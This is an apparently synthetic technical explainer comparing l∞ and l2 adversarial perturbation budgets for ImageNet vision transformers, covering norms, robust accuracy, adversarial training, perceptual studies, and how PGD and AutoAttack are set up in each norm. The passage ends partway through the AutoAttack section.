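# l∞ and l2 adversarial budgets for ImageNet vision transformers: how the threat model changes measured robust accuracy

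## Adversarial perturbations, norms and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Small, deliberately chosen changes to those pixels can make a network return the wrong label even when a person sees no difference. Researchers measure how well a classifier withstands such changes by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a fixed limit. The limit consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius, which is the maximum size allowed. Robust accuracy depends on both, so the same network can score well under one norm and poorly under another. Much of the recent evidence for this comes from testing vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on ImageNet,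 a large standard collection of labelled photographs.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an adversary designs to make a machine learning system produce erroneous output. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), a study of a base-size vision transformer, uses untargeted attacks on ImageNet and describes them as harder to defend against than the targeted attacks of some earlier work.

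A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can test a claim of robustness, since an attacker who may change the whole image always succeeds. The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows the network and all its parameters. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption by Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

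The capabilities take a formula. Write an image x as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 such numbers. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length, from the set

Δ = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1 }.

The bars stand for the chosen norm, and the radius ε is the attacker's budget. The requirement on x + δ keeps the result a valid image, so a pixel already at full brightness cannot get brighter. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the main public leaderboard for robust models, gives only the norm condition. In practice, the attack software clips pixel values to the valid range.

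### The norms on three pixels

The l∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute entry. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or Euclidean length. Several ImageNet experiments also report the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries.

Take a grey image of three pixels and the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its l∞ norm is 0.04, the size of the larger change. Its l2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = √0.0025 = 0.05, and its l1 norm is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. Two more perturbations show how the norms part company:

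| Perturbation | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.04 | 0.069 | 0.12 |
| (0.05, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In a three-pixel grayscale image, an attacker with an l∞ budget of 0.04 may shift all three pixels by 0.04 but may not shift a single pixel by 0.05. An l2 budget of 0.05 allows the single-pixel shift but not the three-pixel one. The l∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so changing one value by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The l2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes, so the attacker has to choose between a small change everywhere and a larger change in a few places. The difference between the two budgets grows with the number of values and is very large for a 224×224 RGB image, which has 150,528.

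### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. For robust accuracy, an image counts as correct only if the classifier f returns the true label y for every perturbation in the allowed set. Over n test images,

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The minimum picks out the worst case for each image separately, and the sum then averages over images. Since δ = 0 always belongs to the set, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

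Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images for which the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err has a norm greater than ε. For a fixed model and norm, it cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Carlini and colleagues use this fact to check attacks. If an attack succeeds less often at a larger ε, it is probably faulty. They also point out that with an l∞ budget of 0.5, no classifier can do better than guessing, because the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

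Computing the true robust accuracy of a large network is infeasible. Croce and colleagues point out that exact computation for these norm balls is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Experimenters therefore run attacks and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly. This figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because an attack may miss a perturbation that exists, and a weak attack can leave the bound far too high.

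*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, illustrates both points. For a base-size vision transformer with the defence, accuracy under a standard gradient attack falls from 76.13% at l∞ 2/255 to 58.62% at 20/255, and from 76.71% at l2 0.5 to 69.30% at l2 3. Accuracy falls as the budget grows, as the argument above requires, but the figures themselves deserve little trust because the attacker in this test did not know the defence existed. The paper labels these results an upper bound and reports stricter tests separately. Carlini and colleagues regard evaluations against such an uninformed attacker as of very limited use.

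### Pixel scale

The meaning of a perturbation radius depends on the pixel scale. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most robustness papers divide these values by 255 first. Converting back to the 0–255 scale multiplies both the l∞ and l2 norms of a perturbation by 255. An l∞ radius of 4/255 (about 0.0157) on the 0–1 scale is therefore a radius of 4 on the 0–255 scale, or four brightness steps per value, and an l2 radius of 2 becomes 510. Confusing the two scales makes a comparison invalid. For example, an l2 radius of 3 on the 0–255 scale is only about 0.012 on the 0–1 scale, which is less than the change l∞ 4/255 allows in a single colour value.

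Normalisation can also lead to the wrong radius, because most networks do not receive raw 0–1 values. PyTorch's documentation page for a large vision transformer, *torchvision.models.vit l 16*, describes preprocessing that rescales pixels to 0–1, subtracts a mean for each colour channel (0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue) and divides by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). A perturbation is the difference between two images, so subtracting the means leaves it unchanged, but the division enlarges it by a factor of about 4.4. An l∞ cap of 4/255 becomes about 0.07. An l2 ball becomes an ellipsoid that no single radius describes exactly, because the standard deviations differ slightly between channels. If someone applies a radius of 4/255 to the normalised values by mistake, the attacker has only about 0.9/255 on the original scale, and the model will look far more robust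 than it is. All radii below refer to the 0–1 scale before normalisation.

### ImageNet-1K and the vision transformer

Nearly all of this work uses ImageNet-1K, a version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and a separate validation set for testing. Researchers usually resize and crop the images to 224 × 224 pixels. Because strong attacks are slow, many papers report robust accuracy on a fixed subset of 5,000 validation images that RobustBench selected.

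*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies a network design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the image into square patches, most often of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches at the usual resolution. The same linear map converts each patch's 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers into a vector of fixed width called a token. (Some later models replace this "patch stem" with a "convolutional stem", a short sequence of small, overlapping filters.) The model adds to each token a learned vector that encodes its position, and puts one extra token, the class token, at the front.

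The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers, each with an attention step and a small two-layer network, the MLP. Attention compares each token with all the tokens, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the tokens' content to that token. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The MLP then processes each token separately. Attention spans the whole image from the first layer onwards, so a change to one patch can affect every token almost immediately. After the last layer, a linear classifier uses the class token to score the 1,000 labels, although some variants, including the one in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, use the average of the other tokens instead.

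ViT-B ("base") and ViT-L ("large") follow this same plan at two sizes. The suffix in ViT-B/16 gives the patch side in pixels.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (layers) | 12 | 24 |
| Width (numbers per token) | 768 | 1,024 |
| Width inside the MLP | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Attention heads | 12 | 16 |
| Parameters | 86.57 million | 304.33 million |
| Operations per 224 × 224 image | 17.6 billion | 61.6 billion |

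The shapes come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the parameter counts from *SiNGER* (2025) and the operation counts from *DeiT III* (2022). (*SiNGER* lists twice as many operations, presumably because it counts each multiplication and each addition separately.)

ViT-L thus has about 3.5 times as many parameters as ViT-B, and the formulas in *DeViT* (2023) show how they are divided within each layer. With token width D and an MLP four times as wide, the attention step has about 4D² parameters and the MLP about 8D². ViT-B's 12 layers at width 768 therefore have roughly 85 million parameters, and ViT-L's 24 layers at width 1,024 have roughly 302 million. Doubling the depth multiplies the count by 2, and the extra width multiplies it by (1,024/768)² ≈ 1.8. The patch map, position vectors and final classifier contain the few remaining parameters. Any difference in robustness between the two models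 therefore combines the effects of depth and width.

Published parameter counts for ViT-L vary slightly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give 307 million, and PyTorch's *torchvision.models.vit_l_32* lists 306.5 million for a version with 32 × 32 patches, which has a larger patch-embedding layer. A discrepancy in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) matters more. Its comparison of robust models lists 304 million parameters for a ViT-H/14, the next size up ("huge"), but Dosovitskiy and colleagues and *DeiT III* both give about 632 million. The 304 million is ViT-L's count, so a reader going by parameters alone could mistake the entry for a ViT-L.

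### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make its average loss small on the training images. The loss L is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

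The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for the current network, and the outer minimisation chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the training program runs a short attack against the current network, computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images and updates the parameters. The attack has to be short because every step requires another pass through the network. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* uses 2 attack steps in training and 40 in testing, and Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

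Mądry and colleagues also found, on the small image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. This is one reason to expect higher robust accuracy from ViT-L than from ViT-B, but results on such small datasets are weak evidence of how large the gain should be on ImageNet.

The norm enters training only through the set Δ. For a model trained on l∞ perturbations, l∞ is the "seen" threat model and l2 is an "unseen" one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) train only against l∞ and use l2 and l1 only for testing. Low accuracy in such a test does not refute a claim of l∞ robustness. Carlini and colleagues argue more generally that if a defence is claimed to be robust up to an l2 norm of 1.5, an l∞ attack outside that threat model does not refute the claim, but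 it does show how far the defence is useful.

### The usual radii

The most common setting for ImageNet is l∞ with ε = 4/255. RobustBench uses it for its leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues call it the standard radius. They also test at 8/255 because even larger changes than 4/255 might still be imperceptible. The common l2 radii are 2 and 3. Singh and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use 2, along with an l1 radius of 75.

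These radii are conventions. Croce and colleagues take theirs from earlier literature, where they were chosen so that an image's true label should stay the same anywhere within the budget. That requirement rules out very large radii but gives no reason to prefer 4/255 to 3/255 or 5/255. It also does not make l∞ 4/255 and l2 2 equally severe, even though papers print the two results in adjacent columns. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, RobustBench uses l∞ 8/255 and l2 0.5, which are twice the ImageNet l∞ radius and a quarter of the usual ImageNet l2 radius.

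## What each budget allows on one 224 × 224 image

Comparing the usual ImageNet budgets on a single image takes simple arithmetic. Most of it uses only d = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image, and √d ≈ 388.

### The same picture under both budgets

An attacker who uses the whole l∞ budget moves every value by 4/255. This is always possible, because a value too bright to go up by that much can go down instead. The perturbation then has an l2 norm of √d × 4/255 ≈ 6.09, about three times an l2 budget of 2 and twice an l2 budget of 3. Even random noise, with each change drawn uniformly between −4/255 and 4/255, has an l2 norm of about 6.09/√3 ≈ 3.5, which exceeds the usual l2 budgets. Nearly all of the l∞ ball, by volume, therefore lies outside the l2 ball of radius 3.

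An l2 budget of 2 looks small by comparison. Spread evenly, it changes each value by 2/388 ≈ 0.0052, or about 1.3/255. But the attacker does not have to spread it evenly. The budget is enough to move k values by 4/255 as long as k × (4/255)² is at most 2², which gives k = 127.5² ≈ 16,256 values, or 10.8% of the image. That is roughly the content of 21 of the 196 patches that a ViT-B/16 reads. An attacker who concentrates on a single patch, with its 768 values, can move each of them by 2/√768 ≈ 0.072, or 18/255. At the extreme, the budget covers four values moved across the full range from 0 to 1. (Those four have to start at black or white. A mid-grey value can move by only 0.5, and the budget covers sixteen of those.)

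| | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 | l2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change per value, spread evenly | 4/255 | 1.3/255 | 2.0/255 |
| Values that can move by 4/255 | 150,528 (100%) | 16,256 (10.8%) | 36,576 (24.3%) |
| Even change within a single 16 × 16 patch | 4/255 | 18/255 | 28/255 |
| Values that can cross the full range | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Largest possible l2 norm | 6.09 | 2 | 3 |

So neither ball contains the other, as in the three-pixel example. Even a perturbation in a random direction leaves the l∞ ball when its l2 norm is 2, because it changes about 350 of the values by more than 4/255.

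### Why the exact conversions are useless in practice

Two inequalities relate the norms for every perturbation δ with d entries:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The left side is an equality when only one entry differs from zero, and the right side when all entries have the same size. It follows that an l2 ball of radius r fits inside the l∞ ball of radius r, and that an l∞ ball of radius r fits inside the l2 ball of radius r√d. A larger set of allowed perturbations can only lower robust accuracy, so for any one model

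accuracy at l2 6.09 ≤ accuracy at l∞ 4/255 ≤ accuracy at l2 0.0157.

No tighter bounds than these hold for every model, but the two l2 radii differ by a factor of 388, and between them a model's accuracy can fall from close to its clean accuracy to almost zero. The bounds on l2 accuracy from l∞ tests are even looser. A test at l∞ 1.3/255 gives an upper limit on accuracy at l2 2, but a guaranteed lower limit would need a test at l∞ 1, where the attacker can replace the entire image. A result at l2 2 or 3 therefore gives no guarantee at l∞ 4/255, and vice versa.

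The conversions are loose because they have to cover perturbations of every shape, from a change in one value to a uniform change across the image. An attacker picks the shape that most harms a particular model, so a useful comparison has to account for the model.

### The loss increase to first order

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, a list of d numbers in which gᵢ gives the rate at which the loss rises as value i rises. For a small perturbation,

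L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ,

and the attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes the sum as large as possible.

Under l∞ each entry has its own cap, so the attacker can maximise every term separately. The best choice is δᵢ = ε∞ · sign(gᵢ), which adds ε∞|gᵢ| to the loss for each entry and ε∞‖g‖₁ in total. Under l2 the entries share one budget. The sum is at most ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the attacker reaches this limit with δ = ε₂ g/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε₂‖g‖₂.

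Both results are cases of a general rule that Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To first order, an lp attack of radius ε raises the loss by ε times the lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lq norm, called the dual of the lp norm, appears because the attacker fits δ to the gradient so that the contributions of all the values add up, whereas with random noise they would mostly cancel.

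Which attacker gains more depends on g. Suppose a three-pixel image has budgets of ε∞ = 0.04 and ε₂ = 0.05. If g = (3, −4, 0), the l∞ attacker gains 0.04 × 7 = 0.28 and the l2 attacker, using δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), gains 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. If g = (0, −5, 0), the l∞ attacker gains 0.20 and the l2 attacker still gains 0.25.

The two budgets do equal damage when ε∞‖g‖₁ = ε₂‖g‖₂, that is, when

‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ = ε₂ / ε∞.

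With an l∞ radius of 4/255, the right-hand side is 127.5 for an l2 radius of 2 and 191.25 for an l2 radius of 3. The left-hand side measures how widely the gradient is spread over the image. It equals 1 if the loss depends on a single value, √k if it depends equally on k values and on no others, and √d ≈ 388 if it depends equally on all d values. The l2 budget of 2 and the l∞ budget of 4/255 are therefore equally damaging at k ≈ 16,256, the same 10.8% of the image as before. The l2 budget is more damaging if the gradient is concentrated on less than about a tenth of the values, and the l∞ budget is more damaging if it is spread more widely.

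If the gradient's entries are independent draws from a zero-mean Gaussian, their average absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times their standard deviation, so the ratio of the gradient's l1 norm to its l2 norm is about 0.80 × 388 ≈ 310. In that case, l∞ 4/255 raises the loss 2.4 times as much as l2 2 and 1.6 times as much as l2 3, and an l2 radius of about 4.9 would raise the loss equally. For a Laplace distribution, which is more peaked, the ratio is 274 and the equivalent radius is 4.3. By this estimate, l∞ 4/255 is harsher than the usual l2 budgets unless the gradient is quite concentrated. Some parts of a photograph matter more to the label than others, so the ratio for real gradients may differ from the Gaussian figure.

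### Does one exchange rate fit all models?

Some evidence suggests that protection against one norm also protects against others, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded from experiments on CIFAR-10. They trained some convolutional networks with l∞ and l2 adversarial examples and others with direct penalties on the gradient. Across these networks, the average l1 and l2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional, with the same slope for every training method. However, all the networks shared one architecture, and in a further experiment the slope changed with the size of the input image.

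On ImageNet, a model's l2 robust accuracy cannot be predicted from its l∞ robust accuracy alone. Singh and colleagues trained two versions of ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network, against l∞ 4/255 with the same basic recipe. At l∞ 4/255, the version with a patch stem reached 37.1% robust accuracy and the version with a convolutional stem reached 37.6%. At l2 2, they scored 28.9% and 40.2%, so a half-point gap became an 11-point gap. Some pairs of base-size models even change order between the two threat models. A more concentrated gradient in the patch-stem network could explain the ConvNeXt-T result, but accuracies alone cannot confirm it.

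### Limits of the linear argument

The first-order formula is exact only for infinitely small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate at finite radii, although the first-order term explained most of the vulnerability in their experiments. Their CIFAR-10 comparison used an l∞ radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255, a third of the usual ImageNet radius. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256, with even smaller attacks of about 0.2/255, the gradient at the original image was on average half as large as in its surroundings, so the linear formula predicted about half the actual rise in loss.

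There's little reason to expect the error to be proportionally the same in both norms, which would leave the exchange rate unchanged. The two attacks change the image in different directions, and an l∞ perturbation of 4/255 is three times as large in Euclidean distance as an l2 perturbation of 2, so it can encounter more curvature.

The valid pixel range also affects the two attackers differently. When the gradient points towards making a white pixel brighter, the l∞ attacker loses that value's contribution, while the l2 attacker can use the saved budget elsewhere. Images with large black or white areas therefore slightly favour the l2 attacker.

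Raising the loss changes the label only when the score of another class overtakes the score of the correct one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues quote a 2017 bound by Hein and Andriushchenko on the size of the perturbation this takes. Its lp norm must be at least the gap between the two scores divided by the largest dual norm of that gap's gradient within the ball. The comparison between l∞ and l2 budgets therefore still depends on the l1 and l2 norms of a gradient, but the gradient is that of a score difference. Because these norms can vary within the ball and differ from image to image, an exchange rate between the budgets for a whole model is at best an average.

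### What changes with resolution

Copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block enlarges the image to 448 × 448. Enlarging a perturbation in the same way leaves its l∞ norm unchanged but doubles its l2 norm, because the sum of squares has four times as many terms. An attacker with a fixed l∞ budget can therefore still use every earlier perturbation, as well as finer ones. An attacker with a fixed l2 budget must halve the strength of any pattern that used the whole budget.

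In general, a fixed ε∞ keeps the limit on each value while the largest l2 norm under it grows as ε∞√d. A fixed ε₂ keeps the total while the average change (the root mean square) shrinks as ε₂/√d. Since √d is proportional to the side of the image, the effect is easy to tabulate:

| Image side in pixels | √d | l2 norm of 4/255 everywhere | l2 2 spread evenly | l2 radius that keeps the average at 1.3/255 |
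|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 55 | 0.87 | 9.2/255 | 0.29 |
| 224 | 388 | 6.09 | 1.3/255 | 2 |
| 384 | 665 | 10.4 | 0.77/255 | 3.4 |
| 448 | 776 | 12.2 | 0.66/255 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues describe a fixed l∞ radius as a stronger attack at higher resolution, so they were surprised to find that robust accuracy could rise with test resolution.

The gradient changes with resolution too. For randomly initialised networks built from fully connected or convolutional layers, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the l2 norm of the gradient does not depend on d, while the l1 norm grows as √d. Before training, a fixed l2 budget therefore does the same first-order damage at every resolution, while the damage from a fixed l∞ budget grows in proportion to the image's side length. To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. The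 l1 norm still grew as √d after ordinary training, but increasingly strong adversarial training reduced and eventually removed this growth. The theorems do not cover networks with residual connections, which vision transformers have, so they are only a guide to what may happen in ViT-B and ViT-L.

#### The √d rule

A fixed l2 radius allows less change per value at higher resolution, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose scaling it by the rule εₚ = ε∞ · d^(1/p), which for l2 gives ε₂ = ε∞√d. This keeps the typical change per value constant. It also keeps the ratio between the l2 norms of the image and the perturbation constant, because natural photographs have roughly the same statistics at every scale and the image's norm therefore grows as √d too. The rule worked fairly well in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the l2 and l∞ plots of accuracy and vulnerability against training strength nearly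 coincided after rescaling. They claim only that the rule gives the right order of magnitude, since the eye's sensitivity also depends on how fine a pattern is.

The rule favors the l2 attack when used to match the two norms at a single resolution. It pairs l∞ 4/255 with l2 6.09, the smallest l2 ball that contains the whole l∞ ball, so no model can be more robust under l2 than under l∞, whatever its architecture. If the gradient were Gaussian, the l2 attack would increase the loss about 1.25 times as much as the l∞ attack, to first order.

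Rescaling the l2 radius is easier to justify between resolutions, but a larger total budget also permits larger local changes. At 448 × 448 the radius rises from 2 to 4. An attacker can then move sixteen values across the full range instead of four, or every value in a 16 × 16 patch by 37/255 instead of 18/255. How serious this is depends on whether "local" refers to scene content or to pixels. A 16 × 16 patch of the enlarged image shows only a quarter as much of the scene, and the 32 × 32 block that shows the same content as the old patch can still change by 18/255. Rescaling therefore changes nothing for an attacker who alters one object in the scene, but if a transformer still cuts its input into 16-pixel patches, each token can receive twice the perturbation.

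The rule also helps compare the conventions for different datasets. The usual CIFAR-10 radii, l∞ 8/255 and l2 0.5, have an l2-to-l∞ ratio of about 16, which is 29% of that dataset's √d. The ImageNet radii of 4/255 and 2 have a ratio of 127.5, or 33% of √d. The two conventions therefore set the l2 budget at nearly the same strength relative to the l∞ budget.

### Matching the budgets by what people can see

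Researchers usually justify small budgets by saying that the changes should be hard to notice, so another way to pair the radii is to choose the l∞ and l2 values at which perturbations become equally visible. This requires each radius to correspond to a fixed degree of visibility, and studies with human participants mostly show that it doesn't.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to name what they saw in small images. For CIFAR-10, they made two sets of perturbed images at the same radius, one optimised to stay similar to the originals and the other to look different. At an l2 distance of 6, participants named 89% of the first set and 57% of the second correctly, against 93% of unaltered images. At an l∞ distance of 0.1, they named 79% and 36% correctly, against 91% of unaltered images. A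 single radius can therefore include both images people recognise easily and images they often get wrong.

These radii are far larger than the ImageNet ones. On a 32 × 32 image, an l2 norm of 6 amounts to about 28/255 per value, and an l∞ radius of 0.1 is more than six times 4/255. The study therefore gives no reason to think that an l∞ radius of 4/255 can hide an object from a person. It also offers a rough check of the √d rule, which pairs l∞ 0.1 with an l2 radius of 5.5 at this image size, close to the 6 in the study. If the rule equalised visibility, people should have done about equally well under both norms, but they did clearly worse under l∞. This evidence is only suggestive because the methods for making the images differed somewhat between the two norms.

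Images can also look almost the same despite a large l2 or l∞ distance. In CIFAR-10 examples from Sharif and colleagues, a slight shift or rotation produces an l2 distance of at least 15.8 and an l∞ distance of at least 0.87. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point and adds that removing a few important edges can change what people see while the lp distance stays small.

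A more direct test of visibility comes from Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* They showed participants three ImageNet photographs, a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 × 299 pixels, and asked them to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. After excluding inattentive participants they had 42 people. If visibility followed some lp norm, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same norm. The medians below, converted to the 0–1 scale, are far apart:

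| Just-noticeable change | Photograph | l∞ | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 red values around the eyes | cat | 37/255 | 2.5 |
| 288 red values at random places | cat | 62/255 | 4.1 |
| Central box of 8 × 12 pixels | cat | 35/255 | 2.3 |
| Central box of 101 × 101 pixels | cat | 12/255 | 8.2 |
| Every value in the image | macaw | 8.5/255 | 17.3 |

The perturbations in the first two rows each change exactly 288 values by equal amounts, so at equal strength they have the same lp norm for every p. People still noticed the change around the eyes much earlier, so no lp norm can explain the difference. Among the measures that Sen and colleagues tried, the l3 norm came closest to human judgement, though it still varied a good deal. They also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

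The same experiment gives a rough idea of how visible the ImageNet perturbations are. On the panda photograph, the median participant noticed noise from a one-step sign attack, which changes all values by about the same amount, at roughly 4/255 per value. On the macaw, noise from a PGD attack became noticeable at an l2 norm of 4.1, or 2/255 per value at that image size. At 224 × 224, an l2 budget of 2 spread evenly is 1.3/255 per value, and a budget of 3 is 2.0/255. So a full l∞ perturbation of 4/255 and an evenly spread l2 perturbation of 3 may both be near the threshold of visibility, with an l2 perturbation of 2 below it. This estimate is based on one photograph for each kind of noise and on participants who could flip back to the original. It applies only to changes spread over the whole picture, because an l2 budget of 3 also allows the just-noticeable small box on the cat, which changes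 values by nearly nine times the l∞ cap.

Two smaller studies also indicate that pixel norms measure similarity poorly. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) collected human ratings of adversarial images to compare fifteen possible replacements for these norms. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty participants picked the images closest to an original, and their ranking differed from the l1 norm's.

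A learned measure may match human judgements better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS, which compares a convolutional network's internal activations on two images. Online participants judged seven kinds of perturbation, including l∞ and l2, at several strengths each, and LPIPS tracked their judgements well across all seven. In principle, an experimenter could use it to choose l∞ and l2 radii that are equally visible. Sen and colleagues had a much worse result with another network-based distance. For the macaw, just-noticeable adversarial noise had a median distance of 13.6, while just-noticeable scattered red dots had one of 1.8. But they used only the last hidden layer of one network, where adversarial noise should have the greatest effect, whereas LPIPS combines many layers.

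A distance computed by a network can also be attacked. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested image encoders on a task in which people had chosen which of two pictures was more similar to a third. A standard base-size transformer, DINO, matched 90.2% of the human choices, but only 1.1% when an attacker could change the third picture within l∞ 4/255, and 1.3% within l2 3. Adversarial training against l∞ 4/255 raised agreement to 72.2% under the l∞ attack and 73.2% under the l2 attack, and slightly improved it on unmodified images. After the same kind of training, a large CLIP transformer scored 65.4% under l∞ and 52.2% under l2. At these radii, the l2 attack was therefore slightly weaker than the l∞ attack against the trained DINO model but much stronger against the trained CLIP model.

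## How PGD and AutoAttack measure robust accuracy in each norm

A weak attack inflates robust accuracy, so two scores can differ because of the budgets, the attacks or both. The attacks also work differently under l∞ and l2.

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, ran several attacks on the same ViT-B at l∞ 4/255. They had trained the model on ImageNet for ten epochs against 5-step attacks. Early in training, they weakened these attacks by leaving some patches unperturbed and ignoring the gradient through some attention blocks. The model labels 69.10% of unmodified images correctly, and only those images need to be attacked.

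### One PGD step in each norm

PGD (projected gradient descent) starts somewhere inside the ball and repeats a short cycle. The program computes the gradient g of the loss at x + δ, moves δ by a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and brings δ back if it has left the ball. Under l∞ the update is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε),

where the clip acts on each value separately. Under l2 it is

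δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖₂, followed by δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂).

These are the same directions that gave the largest first-order increase in loss for each budget. For both norms, the program then clips x + δ to [0, 1].

Suppose three grey pixels have the gradient (3, −4, 0) at every step, the step size is 0.03, and the budgets are 0.04 under l∞ and 0.05 under l2. The perturbation δ starts at zero. The first l∞ step gives δ = (0.03, −0.03, 0). The second would give (0.06, −0.06, 0), which the attack clips to (0.04, −0.04, 0). The first l2 step gives δ = (0.018, −0.024, 0). The second would give (0.036, −0.048, 0), which has length 0.06, so the attack multiplies it by 0.05/0.06 and gets (0.03, −0.04, 0).

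If the second pixel was at 0.02, it can't fall by 0.04, so the last clip changes its entry to −0.02. The l2 perturbation then has length only 0.036, and later steps can use the rest of the budget on the first pixel.

### Why the settings don't carry over

The step size α is the change to each pixel value under l∞ and the Euclidean length of the step under l2. Mo and colleagues use an l∞ step of 2/255 in training, so two steps in the same direction take the perturbation of a pixel value from zero to the cap of 4/255. One such step on a 224 × 224 image has an l2 length of about 3.0, which is more than the whole l2 budget of 2.

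If someone switches the code to l2 but keeps α = 2/255 ≈ 0.0078, 20 steps cover at most 0.16, or 8% of the radius. The attack would need 255 steps in a straight line to reach the edge of the ball, so the measured robust accuracy would be misleadingly high. If someone instead uses an l2 step of 0.25 for l∞, each step changes every value by about 16 times its cap. Clipping then sets the change to +4/255 or −4/255, so the attack can never reach the values in between.

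A common rule sets the step size α to 2.5 times the radius divided by the number of steps, so the attack can cross the ball and still have some movement left. With 20 steps, α is 0.5/255 for an l∞ radius of 4/255 and 0.25 for an l2 radius of 2.

The projection must also match the norm. If an l2 attack has a budget of 2, clipping each value of the perturbation to ±2 doesn't constrain it, because pixel values range from 0 to 1. Rescaling an l∞ perturbation to a Euclidean length of 4/255 leaves a change of about 0.01/255 per value. The random starting point has to change too, because uniform noise between −4/255 and 4/255 falls outside the usual l2 balls.

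### AutoAttack's four attacks

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that experimenters would not have to choose a step size or rely on a single loss. Two of its four attacks use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, where ε is the radius of the budget. At fixed checkpoints, if the loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. Because the first step is a multiple of the radius, the same rule works in both norms.

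The first attack runs APGD on the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Rounding can make the gradient of this loss zero. Suppose a model's four highest scores are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the correct class scores 5. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no predicted label, but the probabilities of the wrong classes fall to about e⁻²⁰⁰ or less, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, so PGD has no direction to follow, although the same perturbations would still fool the model.

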